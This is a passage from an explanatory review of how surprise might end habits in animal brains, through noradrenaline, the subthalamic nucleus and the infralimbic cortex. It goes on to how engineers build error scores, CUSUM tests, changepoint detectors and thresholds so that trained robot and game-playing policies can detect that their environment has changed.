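If surprise can end a habit, something in the brain has to respond to the surprise and change what the person or animal does next. One candidate is noradrenaline, which is released in bursts that accompany surprise and changes in learning. Another is a route through the subthalamic nucleus that can pause a movement within a fraction of a second. Neurons in the medial frontal cortex are also a candidate, because they help monkeys replace an automatic response with a deliberate one. But only one intervention has ended behaviour that a devaluation test had identified as a habit. Rats gave up the behaviour when experimenters switched off the infralimbic cortex, a small area towards the front of the brain. It is unknown whether surprise can also switch off this area.

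### Noradrenaline as an interrupt

Most of the brain's noradrenaline, or norepinephrine, comes from the locus coeruleus, a nucleus in the brainstem. In humans it has fewer than 100,000 neurons that release noradrenaline, but their fibres reach most of the brain, so a burst of firing could affect many regions at once.

Dayan and Yu, in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, compared brief bursts of norepinephrine to interrupts in a computer. An interrupt makes a computer set aside the program it is running to deal with an event, such as a keystroke. A control program specifies in advance which events can cause an interrupt. The interrupt theory concerns brief bursts within a task whose rules stay the same, whereas Yu and Dayan's earlier theory of unexpected uncertainty concerned changes in a task's rules, over minutes or longer.

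Their model simulates a monkey that holds down a bar, releases it when a rare target appears and keeps holding when a common distractor appears. The noradrenaline signal is

signal = P(target | observations) / P(target)

Targets appear on 20 per cent of trials, so the monkey expects a distractor. Each observation matches the true stimulus 67.5 per cent of the time. The first target-like observation raises the probability of a target from 0.2 to 0.34, and the signal from 1 to 1.7. The model releases the bar when the probability passes 0.95, which takes six more target-like observations than distractor-like ones. The signal is then about 4.8. If half of all trials had targets, the signal could not exceed 2, which fits recordings in which these neurons respond less to common targets.

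However, the bursts may help to start the new action instead of stopping the old one. In the recordings, they follow the timing of the animal's response more closely than that of the target, and they disappear when the target requires no action.

An experiment in mice found evidence that noradrenaline helps with both acting and learning. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics of noradrenaline during learned behaviour*, Breton-Provencher, Drummond and colleagues (2022) recorded one burst of noradrenaline activity before the mice responded to a sound and another after the outcome. Switching off the locus coeruleus impaired both the response and later accuracy. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Responds to Surprising Events* emphasises the second effect, learning from surprising outcomes. The first effect complicates the interrupt theory, because noradrenaline can also help an animal carry out a response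 it has already learned.

Bouret and Sara (2005), in *Network reset*, took their idea from crustaceans, in which certain chemicals abruptly interrupt a network of neurons and regroup them into a new network that produces different behaviour. They suggested that a burst from the locus coeruleus has a similar effect in mammals. Their proposal overlaps with Dayan and Yu's interrupt theory, which specifies when a burst should occur, but concentrates on what the burst does to the rest of the brain.

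Guedj, Meunier and colleagues (2017) report in *Could LC-NE-Dependent Adjustment of Neural Gain Drive Functional Brain Network Reorganization?* that raising noradrenaline changes how brain networks work together. They gave three monkeys atomoxetine, a drug that slows the removal of noradrenaline, and scanned them at rest an hour later. Without the drug, activity in a brainstem network that includes the locus coeruleus tended to fall when activity in an attention network rose. With the drug, the two rose and fell together. This is causal evidence that noradrenaline can reorganise networks, but the drug acts for much longer than a burst of noradrenaline, and the experiment did not test whether the monkeys would abandon a routine.

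### Does a burst end a routine or support it?

Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An integrative theory of locus coeruleus-norepinephrine function*, gave bursts of noradrenaline almost the opposite role. In their theory, bursts help an animal respond to events that matter for its current task, which favours staying with that task. A high background level with few bursts favours exploring alternatives, so the signal to leave a routine would be a slow rise in the background level.

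Algermissen, Bijleveld and colleagues (2019), in *Explore or reset?*, tested the two theories in people by measuring the pupil, which tends to widen when the locus coeruleus is active. Participants could switch freely between a demanding memory task that paid a cent per trial and an easy, unpaid task of rating faces. If Aston-Jones and Cohen are right, switching to the easy task and switching back should have opposite effects on the pupil. If bursts reset the brain for any new task, both switches should have the same effect.

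Pupils widened briefly around switches in both directions, which fits the reset theory better. The researchers had predicted a change before the switch but found none in their first study of 31 people. They saw the widening only when they looked at a later period, centred on the switch, and then ran a second study of 31 people to check it. The pupil response therefore accompanies a change of task, but there is no good evidence that it precedes one. The switches also didn't require a surprise, since participants made them whenever they liked.

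Surprise can also widen the pupil when it has nothing to do with the task. Zhao, Chait and colleagues (2019) played 20 short tones a second while people listened for brief silences (*Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity*). When a repeating pattern of tones became random, pupils began to widen about 0.7 seconds later, and the widening peaked at about 1.7 seconds. When random tones settled into a repeating pattern, pupils showed no measurable response, although people can detect both changes equally well when asked to.

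Filipowicz and colleagues played listeners tones from a source that, at times, switched sides almost every time. They concluded that an unexpected lack of change could also trigger a reset.

These results suggest that an arousal signal would respond to the professor's barrier but not to the driver's wrong turn, because the street the driver turns onto looks just as expected.

### Arousal after changepoints and oddballs

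Li and colleagues (August 2026) tested a theory that combines the ideas of interrupt and reset. In this theory, a surprising event triggers a burst of noradrenaline, which helps the brain replace its current representation of the situation with another. In the restaurant example, the diner stops assuming that the regular chef is cooking.

On each trial, participants saw two coloured patches for a fifth of a second, reproduced both colours from memory and then predicted the next two. In one block of 120 trials, the average colours sometimes changed abruptly, at what are called changepoints. In the other, the averages drifted slightly, and there were occasional oddballs from anywhere on the colour wheel. Each patch had a 15 per cent chance of a changepoint or oddball on any trial, and participants knew which kind of block they were in.

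The task measures both how fast people learn and how much their expectations distort perception. Suppose someone predicts a colour at 100° on the wheel, sees one at 140° and reproduces it at 136°. The prediction was wrong by 40° and the reproduction is shifted 4° towards it, so the bias is 4/40, or 0.1. Some bias is useful when predictions are good, because it reduces memory errors. After a changepoint or oddball, the prediction is unreliable, so the bias should shrink.

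The researchers registered five predictions before the experiment. First, pupil dilation and the P300, an electrical response detected by electrodes on the scalp, would increase when a colour suggested a change of situation. Second, these responses would accompany less bias. Third, they would accompany faster learning after changepoints but slower learning after oddballs. Fourth, an oddball would produce a second dilation, as the participant mentally returned to the usual situation before predicting the next colour. Fifth, the more closely a person's arousal was related to bias, the more closely it would be related to learning.

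All five predictions held, although several effects were modest. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the average effect divided by its variation between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Predicted effect | Pupil | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Larger response to a likely change | 0.50 | about 0.4 |
| Less bias in the changepoint block | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Less bias in the oddball block | 0.27 | 0.50 |
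| Faster learning in the changepoint block | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Slower learning in the oddball block | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Second dilation after an oddball | 0.32 | not tested |

The first row probably overstates the effect because it covers only the parts of the recordings where the effect was significant. For the fifth prediction, Li and colleagues combined the pupil and EEG signals and found an effect of 0.29.

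The P300 has an early part over the front of the head, the P3a, and a later part further back, the P3b. Only the P3a, about 450 milliseconds after the colours appeared, reliably increased with the probability of a change. The registered prediction did not distinguish between the two parts, so this result needs a new test, although an earlier experiment had also linked the P3a more closely to learning. Li and colleagues suggest that the P3b reflects the updating of working memory, which their task required on every trial. They could not explain why activity towards the back of the head was lower when a change was likely.

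The second dilation also came later than expected. It appeared 0.2 to 1.5 seconds after participants made their predictions, but according to the theory, the mental switch should have come before them. Li and colleagues point out that in monkeys the pupil peaks 600 to 800 milliseconds after the locus coeruleus fires, so the neural signal could still have come in time. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether arousal caused the switch or followed it.

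Both measures are also indirect. Acetylcholine, serotonin and orexin can affect the pupil, and so can mental effort, which may be higher on surprising trials. EEG has a similar problem. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of how people explore and adapt, found that surprise, novelty and reward each contributed separately to brain responses around 300 milliseconds after an event.

He, Hong and Sajda (2023) found in *Pupillary response is associated with the reset and switching* that people with larger pupil responses to a rare sound also had stronger signals from brain networks active late in the trial to those active early (r = 0.64). This fits the idea of a reset, but a correlation between people doesn't show that arousal caused the stronger signals. Pupil responses peaked about 1.4 seconds after the sound, a second after people typically pressed the button, so the peak itself came too late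 to guide their response.

Li and colleagues' task trained no habits, because participants had to reproduce and predict new colours on every trial. Arousal rose after both changepoints and oddballs, but learning changed in opposite directions. A burst of arousal could therefore interrupt a routine in either case, but the brain would need other information to decide whether to abandon the routine for good. Habits might also weaken the arousal signal, since in Moore and colleagues' study, mice's pupils reacted less to errors after responding had become habitual.

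### A fast pause through the subthalamic nucleus

An unexpected sound can suppress movement well before the pupil begins to widen. Wessel and Aron (2013) stimulated people's motor cortex with magnetic pulses and found that the response in a hand muscle was weaker about 150 milliseconds after such a sound. The task didn't use that muscle, so the sound seemed to suppress movement in general.

The proposed pathway for interrupting a routine action runs from the frontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. When active, this nucleus strengthens the signals that suppress movement from the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. People use the same pathway when they cancel an action they have already begun to prepare.

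Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, found signs that surprise interrupts thinking by this route too. Participants tried to remember letters, and surprising sounds sometimes disrupted their memory. The sounds produced the same pattern of EEG activity as cancelling an action in a separate task, and the strength of that activity statistically accounted for part of the memory loss. In people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus for treatment, activity there rose after surprising sounds, especially when the sounds disrupted memory.

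These findings are correlational, but an experiment in mice adds causal evidence. In *Causal role for the subthalamic nucleus in interrupting behavior* (2017), Fife, Gutierrez-Reed and colleagues used light to control the nucleus while mice were licking. Briefly activating it made the mice pause or stop, and inhibiting it reduced the effect of a surprising event on their licking. The evidence that surprise interrupts an ongoing action through the subthalamic nucleus is stronger than the evidence for any other signal in this section.

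A pause alone does not mean that a habit has ended, and none of these experiments tested whether behaviour became sensitive to the value of its outcome. But a pause could allow time for a better response to develop. In Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, practice made people press the old key more often only when they were rushed. A surprise that delayed the response might therefore help someone override a habit, if they had a better response available.

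### Conflict before anything goes wrong

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict monitoring and cognitive control*, proposed a warning signal that doesn't depend on a bad outcome. In their theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds when the brain prepares two incompatible actions at once. For two responses, the amount of conflict is

conflict = a₁ × a₂ × w

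where a₁ and a₂ are the activity of each response and w is how strongly they inhibit each other. With w set to 1, a response with an activity of 0.9 produces no conflict if its rival has an activity of 0. If the rival's activity rises to 0.3, conflict rises to 0.27, and if both are at 0.6 it reaches 0.36. High conflict leads the brain to pay closer attention to the task. This can explain why people often handle a misleading stimulus better when the previous one was also misleading.

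A conflict signal could warn the driver before the wrong turn, while every prediction about the familiar road is still correct. But it occurs only if the driver's brain has begun preparing the correct turn. If the conversation has made the driver forget the new address, only the old turn is active, so there is no conflict and the signal cannot bring the address back to mind.

The anterior cingulate could also influence noradrenaline. Aston-Jones and Cohen note that it sends direct connections to the locus coeruleus in monkeys. *An Exploration-Exploitation Model Based on Norepinepherine and Dopamine Activity* (McClure and colleagues, 2005) simulates an agent that adds up response conflict over time and tracks how often it earns a reward. When the rewarded target changes, conflict rises and reward falls, which raises the background level of noradrenaline and makes the agent explore until it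 finds the new target. This signal would build up over many trials, so it is better suited to interrupting a routine that has slowly stopped working than to responding to a sudden obstacle.

Most evidence for conflict monitoring comes from recordings of brain activity, and damage to the anterior cingulate doesn't always have the expected effect. Fellows and Farah (2005) tested four people with damage to its upper part in *Is anterior cingulate cortex necessary for cognitive control?* The patients adjusted to conflict and slowed down after errors much as healthy people did. Four people are too few to rule out a role for the area, but conflict monitoring may be able to continue without it.

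### Replacing an automatic response

*Switching from automatic to controlled action by monkey medial frontal cortex* (Isoda and Hikosaka, 2007) studied the pre-supplementary motor area, which is near the anterior cingulate. Monkeys looked at whichever of two coloured targets matched a cue. The same colour was correct for several trials in a row, so the monkeys began to look at it automatically. When the cue changed, they had to stop this eye movement and look at the other target.

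A group of neurons became active when the monkeys switched successfully. Electrically stimulating the area turned some fast, wrong eye movements into slower, correct ones, which is causal evidence that the area can help with switching. Further tests suggested it first suppresses the automatic response and then strengthens the new one. The following year, Isoda and Hikosaka found neurons with a similar activity pattern in the subthalamic nucleus, so the two areas may work together.

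The monkeys did more than pause, because they also made the correct alternative response. But an automatic response built up over a few trials isn't necessarily a habit. The monkeys wanted the reward throughout, and the experiment didn't test whether they would keep responding after it was devalued. They also switched in response to a cue, before any outcome was worse than expected. The result shows how a brain might carry out a switch after detecting the need for one.

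Karlsson, Tervo and Karpova (2012), in *Network resets in medial prefrontal cortex mark the onset of behavioral uncertainty*, recorded neurons in rats as the conditions for earning rewards changed. When the rats abandoned their old belief and started to explore, most of the neurons changed their activity abruptly and together. Their activity then stayed unstable until the rats settled on a new strategy. This looks much like the reset that Bouret and Sara proposed, but the recordings don't show whether it caused the rats to change strategy.

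A later paper from the same laboratory, *Behavioral variability through stochastic choice and its gating by anterior cingulate cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014), linked such changes to noradrenaline. Rats competed against a computer that tried to predict their choices. Against a strong opponent, they stopped relying on past outcomes and chose almost at random. Manipulating the input from the locus coeruleus to the anterior cingulate could switch rats between strategic and random choice. This is the most direct causal evidence here that noradrenaline can make an animal stop acting on an old belief. But the old behaviour was a strategy that responded to recent rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that noradrenaline can end a habit.

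The effect also depended on where the noradrenaline went. Poe, Foote and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Locus coeruleus* that activity in this brain region influences other areas more specifically than researchers first thought, which makes a single interrupt signal for the whole brain less likely.

An error signal can be present in the frontal cortex without changing behaviour. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which humans and macaques chose between two options, only one of which was rewarded. The rewarded option occasionally changed, so a single missing reward was enough to show that they should switch. Humans switched after 96 per cent of unrewarded choices, but the three macaques switched after only 71 per cent.

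Both species had activity related to reward prediction errors in the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Midbrain dopamine neurons are better known for such signals, although some dopamine signals appear to track repeated actions instead. A computer program used the macaques' error-related activity to identify the best next choice 86 per cent of the time, against about 63 per cent by chance, and its choices were closer to the best strategy than the monkeys' own. The monkeys' brains seem to have had the information, but it didn't reliably guide their choices. A habit might therefore continue because the brain fails to act on an error it has detected.

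### Switching off the infralimbic cortex

Unlike the other candidates, the infralimbic cortex appears to help maintain habits rather than detect that something has gone wrong. In the account Bouton summarises, training shifts control from the dorsomedial striatum and prelimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum and infralimbic cortex. If so, reducing infralimbic activity should weaken an established habit.

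Coutureau and Killcross (2003) tested this in rats trained until their lever pressing no longer depended on the value of the food. Before the test, they infused the infralimbic cortex with a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again, which is further evidence that habit learning doesn't erase goal-directed knowledge.

In *Reversible online control of habitual behavior by optogenetic perturbation of medial prefrontal cortex*, Smith, Virkud and colleagues (2012) trained rats to run through a T-shaped maze, where a cue indicated which arm to enter for a reward. After long training, the rats kept running to one of the rewards on cue even after the researchers had devalued it. The researchers then used light to disrupt infralimbic activity during the runs, which took about three seconds each. The habit broke down after an average of three runs, and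 sometimes during the first. The rats' ability to run the maze and their motivation to consume rewards didn't change, so a loss of energy or appetite can't explain the result.

Over the following weeks, the rats developed a new pattern of running. When the researchers disrupted the infralimbic cortex again, the new pattern stopped, and the habit that the first disruption had ended came back within an average of two runs. Blocking a current routine may therefore bring back an older habit rather than lead to a goal-directed action.

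These experiments show that infralimbic activity can be necessary for a habit, but the experimenters caused the interruption. Surprise might restore goal-directed control by reducing activity in the same area, or it might act through a different mechanism. Recordings during Bouton's pellet swap could help distinguish these possibilities, especially if an experimenter also prevented infralimbic activity from falling and checked whether the habit persisted.

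A later result makes the infralimbic cortex's role less clear. *Inactivation of prelimbic and infralimbic cortex respectively affects minimally-trained and extensively-trained goal-directed actions* (Shipman, Trask and colleagues, 2018) reports the effects of silencing each area in the experiment where food in a second box had unexpectedly kept a practised response goal-directed. Silencing the infralimbic cortex reduced that response even though it was not a habit, while silencing the prelimbic cortex reduced a less practised one.

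In Shipman and colleagues' rats, the practised response depended on the infralimbic cortex even though it was goal-directed. This area may therefore support extensively trained behaviour in general, whether or not it is a habit. If so, infralimbic activity alone cannot show whether an animal's behaviour is habitual or goal-directed, although silencing the area can still make a habit sensitive to devaluation. A surprise may also be able to restore goal-directed control without switching this area off.

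## How can a learning machine detect that its policy no longer fits?

A macaque's brain can register an error that the animal then fails to act on, but most trained policies have no error signal, because they output only actions and no predictions that later events could contradict. A robot that has learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels will still move its arms when it finds a green one, and the movement alone doesn't show whether the robot will manage to wipe up the spill.

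Engineers therefore add a monitor, which usually has four parts. A predictor learns what normal operation looks like. An error score measures how far each new observation departs from it. An accumulator combines scores over time, so that a lasting change counts for more than a brief glitch. A threshold sets how high the combined score must be to raise an alarm. How the agent responds to the alarm is a separate decision.

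### Four error scores

An agent that learns action values already predicts reward, so a monitor can track its reward prediction errors and raise an alarm when they grow. But this works only if the agent still receives rewards after training, when the simulator or person that supplied them may be gone. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that robots trained by imitating demonstrations have no reward function. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) warns that even when rewards are available, an agent in a dangerous setting may be unable to recover by the time they fall.

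A learned dynamics model provides an earlier check. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the monitor can compare that prediction with what happens one step later. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, use several such models, each of which draws a number of possible next states. The score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest draw:

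score = min ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

Using the sampled prediction closest to the outcome allows for randomness. If a ball can bounce left or right, an average prediction lands in the middle and is always wrong, but a set of samples will include some on the correct side.

The third score is the disagreement among the models, measured by the variance of their predictions. Models that learned from the same data tend to disagree more where they had less of it. If three models predict a lander's next vertical speed as −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1, the variance is about 0.007. If the lander drifts into unfamiliar conditions and they predict −0.2, −1.0 and −1.8, the variance rises to 0.43.

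The formula for disagreement doesn't include the actual outcome, so the monitor can compute disagreement before the agent acts, but it can miss a change in familiar conditions. If the lander's engine weakens and its speed turns out to be −1.5, the first three models are all wrong, with squared errors of at least 0.16, but their disagreement is still 0.007. It will rise only if the weak engine carries the lander into states unlike those in the models' training data.

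The fourth score, Bayesian surprise, measures how much an observation changes a model's beliefs, rather than how improbable the observation is. It is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical and never negative. Suppose a model gives a door a 90 per cent chance of being open. The divergence is 0.15 bits if the next image shows the door open and 3.3 bits if it shows it closed. An image of random static is highly improbable, but its Bayesian surprise would be zero because it wouldn't change the model's belief about the door.

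*Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian surprise to choose which moments a robot should store in memory, and shows that in a simple Gaussian model it ranks observations in nearly the same way as prediction error. The choice of features matters more in this system than the choice between the two measures. Leaves rustling in the wind would produce large errors all day in raw pixels, so the researchers compute surprise from the output of a video model that tends to discard such unpredictable detail.

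Zollicoffer and colleagues apply Bayesian surprise to agents with a world model, which summarises past observations and predicts what comes next. Their alarm needs no threshold that a person has to tune. It compares the model's full belief, based on its history and the current image, with what it would believe if one or both were missing. Observations count as normal while

D(full, history only) ≤ D(full, neither) − D(full, image only)

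where D is the divergence between two beliefs. The left side is how much the image changes the belief of a model that remembers its history. The right side is how much the image helps a model with no history. In a familiar room, the three divergences might be 1, 8 and 2, and since 1 is less than 6 there is no alarm. If the rules of the room change, history becomes misleading and the image is harder to interpret, so they might become 9, 8 and 5. Now 9 is greater than 3, and the monitor raises an alarm. The price of having nothing to tune is that a user who wants fewer false alarms, or faster ones, has no setting to change.

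### Adding up small errors

A change that makes every error slightly larger may never produce one that stands out. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for such changes, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The monitor first rescales the errors so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 during normal operation. It then keeps two sums, both starting at 0, and updates them after each error:

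upper = max(0, upper + error − k)

lower = max(0, lower − error − k)

If either sum exceeds the threshold h, the monitor raises an alarm. The allowance k makes the sums shrink toward zero during normal operation. k is usually half the size of the shift that the designer wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

If the errors are 0.4, −0.3, 1.8, 0.9, 1.6, 2.1, 0.7 and 1.9, and k is 0.5, the upper sum goes 0, 0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.8, 4.4, 4.6, 6.0. A threshold of 4 triggers an alarm at the sixth error and a threshold of 5 at the eighth, although none of the errors is extreme. A single error of 4 would raise the sum from 0 to only 3.5, and the sum would fall back to 0 over the next seven steps if the errors returned to 0.

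The statistical software company SAS publishes tables of how long the test takes, on average, to raise an alarm. These are its values for the two-sided test with an allowance of 0.5.

| Shift in the mean error | Steps to alarm, threshold 4 | Steps to alarm, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 168 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 74 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection by only two steps when the mean shifts by one unit. A test applied to each error separately, with the same false alarm rate as the CUSUM at threshold 5, would need about 52 steps to detect that shift. For a shift of four units, this test would be slightly faster, because a single error is then usually enough to trigger an alarm.

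One false alarm every 465 steps may be too many. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would stop for a false alarm about every 47 seconds. Raising the threshold to 6 would extend this to about two minutes, and the monitor would detect a one-unit shift in 12 steps. A monitor that only needs to detect increases in error can drop the lower sum. At a threshold of 5, this doubles the time between false alarms to 931 steps without slowing detection.

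The tables assume that normal errors are independent and that their mean stays constant. An agent's errors often violate both assumptions. For example, a lander's dynamics may be harder to predict near the ground, so its errors would rise together at the end of every normal flight. A designer should measure the false-alarm rate on normal runs rather than rely on the tables.

### Estimating when the change happened

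*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) introduced a method that gives the probability of a change, which a CUSUM alarm does not. The method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint, by keeping a probability for every possible value. Nassar and colleagues' learning rule approximates this full calculation with a single estimate.

Each possible run length has its own prediction, based only on the observations in that run. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm does the following:

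1. It multiplies the probability of each existing run by 1 − H, where H is the hazard rate, and gives a new run a probability of H.
2. It multiplies each of these by the probability density that the run assigned to the new observation.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose errors have scattered around 0 with a variance of 1 for a long time, and the hazard rate is 0.01. The prior for the mean error after a changepoint is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Then four errors of exactly 2 arrive in a row. The probability that a change has occurred since the calm period is 2 per cent after the first error, 11 per cent after the second, 43 per cent after the third and 83 per cent after the fourth. After the fourth, the algorithm assigns a 69 per cent probability to the change having come with the first of the four.

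The CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 gains 1.5 from each of these errors, so it would raise an alarm after the third with a threshold of 4 and after the fourth with a threshold of 5. The two methods are about equally quick here. The Bayesian one also estimates when the change happened, so the agent can discard the data from before it. But it needs a hazard rate and a description of what errors might look like after a change, and its list of run lengths grows by one at every step unless the program drops the unlikely ones.

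### Setting a threshold from successful runs

For complex machines nobody knows the distribution of normal errors, so designers often set the threshold from recorded runs. Conformal prediction does this in a way that guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a robot completes a task 19 times and the designer sets the threshold at the highest error score in any of those runs. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. The chance that the new run crosses the threshold is therefore at most 1 in 20, whatever the distribution of scores.

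Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary during the task because scores rise and fall even in successful runs. At each time step, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a chosen share of new successful runs should stay below the threshold throughout the task.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the designer set the threshold using only successful runs. It also requires enough of those runs. With ten, the argument above can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

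Gorlo and colleagues set their threshold at the median score plus a multiple of the typical deviation. They use medians so that one extreme score doesn't hide the next. For scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 6.0, the threshold is about 1.25, whereas the mean plus one standard deviation is about 4. Their predictor uses only the last 64 values, so a lasting change would soon look normal. That suits a robot that has to record when something new began, but a monitor for a policy should keep comparing current conditions with those in which the policy was learned.

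### What theory guarantees

An agent that keeps learning doesn't need a separate monitor if it tests its own rewards for change. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) showed how to add such tests to many existing learning algorithms. The algorithm has to work well in a stable environment and produce an optimistic estimate of achievable reward, meaning one that is unlikely to be too low while nothing changes.

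Their method schedules copies of the algorithm at random times, for short or long periods. When copies overlap, the shortest one chooses the actions and the others pause. The method runs two tests. One raises an alarm if the agent's average reward falls further below its forecasts than ordinary learning errors can explain. The other raises an alarm if a copy finishes with an average reward too high to fit the forecasts. After either alarm, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again. The margin for error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so the smallest change detectable over 10,000 steps is about a tenth the size of the smallest detectable over 100.

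The first test resembles the original proposal about habits, since disappointing outcomes end the old policy. The second test covers cases where a better option appears but the old one still performs as expected. For example, a commuter who always takes the same train gets no prediction error when a faster line opens elsewhere. The new copies start without the old copy's confidence, so they try other options again and can discover the improvement.

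Wei and Luo prove a limit on the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that always uses the best policy for current conditions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than the smaller of

√(LT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T

T is the number of steps, L is the number of stable periods between changes, and Δ is the total amount of change. The agent doesn't need to know L or Δ in advance. Over a million steps, the first expression is 2,000 (0.002 per step) with four stable periods and 10,000 (0.01 per step) with 100. The second expression is for slow drift, where the rules change a little at every step and L would be enormous. If Δ is 1 over the same million steps, the second expression is about 11,000.

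If the number of changes, L, stays fixed while T grows, the average loss per step goes to zero. If changes keep coming at a constant rate, L grows in proportion to T, so the average loss doesn't go to zero.

The bound applies to total reward over a long period, so it doesn't limit the delay in detecting a particular change, and an agent could satisfy it while making one catastrophic mistake. The guarantee also depends on a proof for the underlying algorithm. Such proofs exist for problems with small tables of states or linear structure, but not for the large neural networks that control most robots. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the agent keeps exploring and learning, whereas companies often deploy fixed policies, for which the evidence comes from experiments.

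### Faults in a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple game in which a policy fires engines to land a spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults, which began a third of the way through a flight of up to 500 steps. The policy had learned to land reliably and didn't adapt during the tests.

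The researchers measured each detector in three ways. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a score from a faulty flight is higher than one from a normal flight at the same stage, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the share of normal scores above a threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty ones. The third is the average delay before an alarm at each detector's own threshold, with the delay counted as 334 steps if no alarm occurs. The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors.

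| Detector | AUROC | False positives when catching 95% | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics-model error | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent observations | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of normal observations | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among models | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.50 | 81% | 146 |

The dynamics model distinguished faulty from normal flights best but was very slow to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of normal transitions, and scores from faulty flights often stayed below it even when they were higher than usual. A lower threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms, so the delay depends on the researchers' choice of threshold as well as the model's ability to detect faults.

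When the researchers multiplied all of the lander's movements by a constant, for example, the dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.93 and took 297 steps to respond. The detector based on recent statistics, such as averages and trends within a window, had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27 steps. The dynamics model was better at detecting larger faults, with an AUROC of 0.61 when movements were 15 per cent larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 120 per cent larger.

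The hardest fault to detect changed the lander's movements only when it fired its main engine. The best AUROC was 0.64, and the dynamics model never raised an alarm. Delayed observations were also hard to detect, at 0.70, since each one would have been normal a few steps earlier. Noisy or missing sensor readings were easy to detect, at over 0.99, but the researchers added those faults to the recordings after the flight, so the policy never reacted to the bad readings.

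The poor result for the cumulative sum doesn't contradict the run-length tables, because the assumptions behind the tables didn't hold. Several detectors' scores rose even during normal flights. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 when the researchers compared late, faulty steps with early, normal ones. The AUROC dropped to 0.54 when they compared the faulty steps with normal flights at the same stage, so most of the detector's apparent success had come from detecting that the flight was nearly over.

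These results come from one game and one policy, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of their benchmark rather than a ranking of methods. Simple statistics also did well in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which describes a detector that uses two numbers, an episode's mean and its similarity to a summary of the training data. The paper reports that the detector was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives on standard tests and needed about 600 times less computation. If many changes show up in such simple statistics, a monitor may not need an elaborate predictor to detect them, though it might still need one to detect a fault tied to one particular action.

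### Changed rules in video games

Zollicoffer and colleagues (first posted in 2023, published at a conference in 2025) tested their alarm on agents in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots that learned from camera images. After training an agent, they changed the rules, for example by making the cars in a road-crossing game invisible, and ran 300 episodes in each changed environment without retraining the agent. They compared their alarm with a detector that Danesh and Fern proposed in 2021, which combines the errors of several models with cumulative sums. They tuned that detector's settings for each environment, while their own alarm had nothing to tune.

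The new alarm had a false-positive rate of 1 per cent or less in every normal environment tested. The older detector averaged 31 per cent in the Atari games and 28 per cent with the simulated robots. The new alarm detected many of the changes almost at once, including the invisible cars. It took about 53 steps to detect that boxers could use only one arm. It took 90 to 113 steps to detect a change in the damping of a simulated four-legged robot, and its scores there hardly distinguished normal from changed conditions (AUROC of 0.51).

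The older detector was sometimes faster. After a small disturbance to a pole-balancing task, it responded within about 6 steps on average, compared with 52 for the new alarm. But its false-positive rate in that task was as high as 68 per cent, and a detector that often raises false alarms will sometimes raise one just after a real change and appear to have detected it quickly. Detection delays are therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate from the same task.

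The monitor's accuracy also depends on how well the world model has learned the normal environment. In one grid world, the agent had always walked from left to right through a door, so its model had never learned what the door looked like from behind. When the researchers disabled the goal, the monitor often flagged the view of the door instead, and its accuracy was 0.49. Training the agent from both sides raised this to 0.91. A well-practised policy makes the problem worse because it keeps returning to the same few situations and provides the model with little data about others.

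### Robots that are about to fail

A robot mainly needs to detect changes in the world that will make its task fail. Many robots now learn by imitation, using a policy that produces a short sequence of movements at a time. Several recent monitors try to predict failure while such a robot is working.

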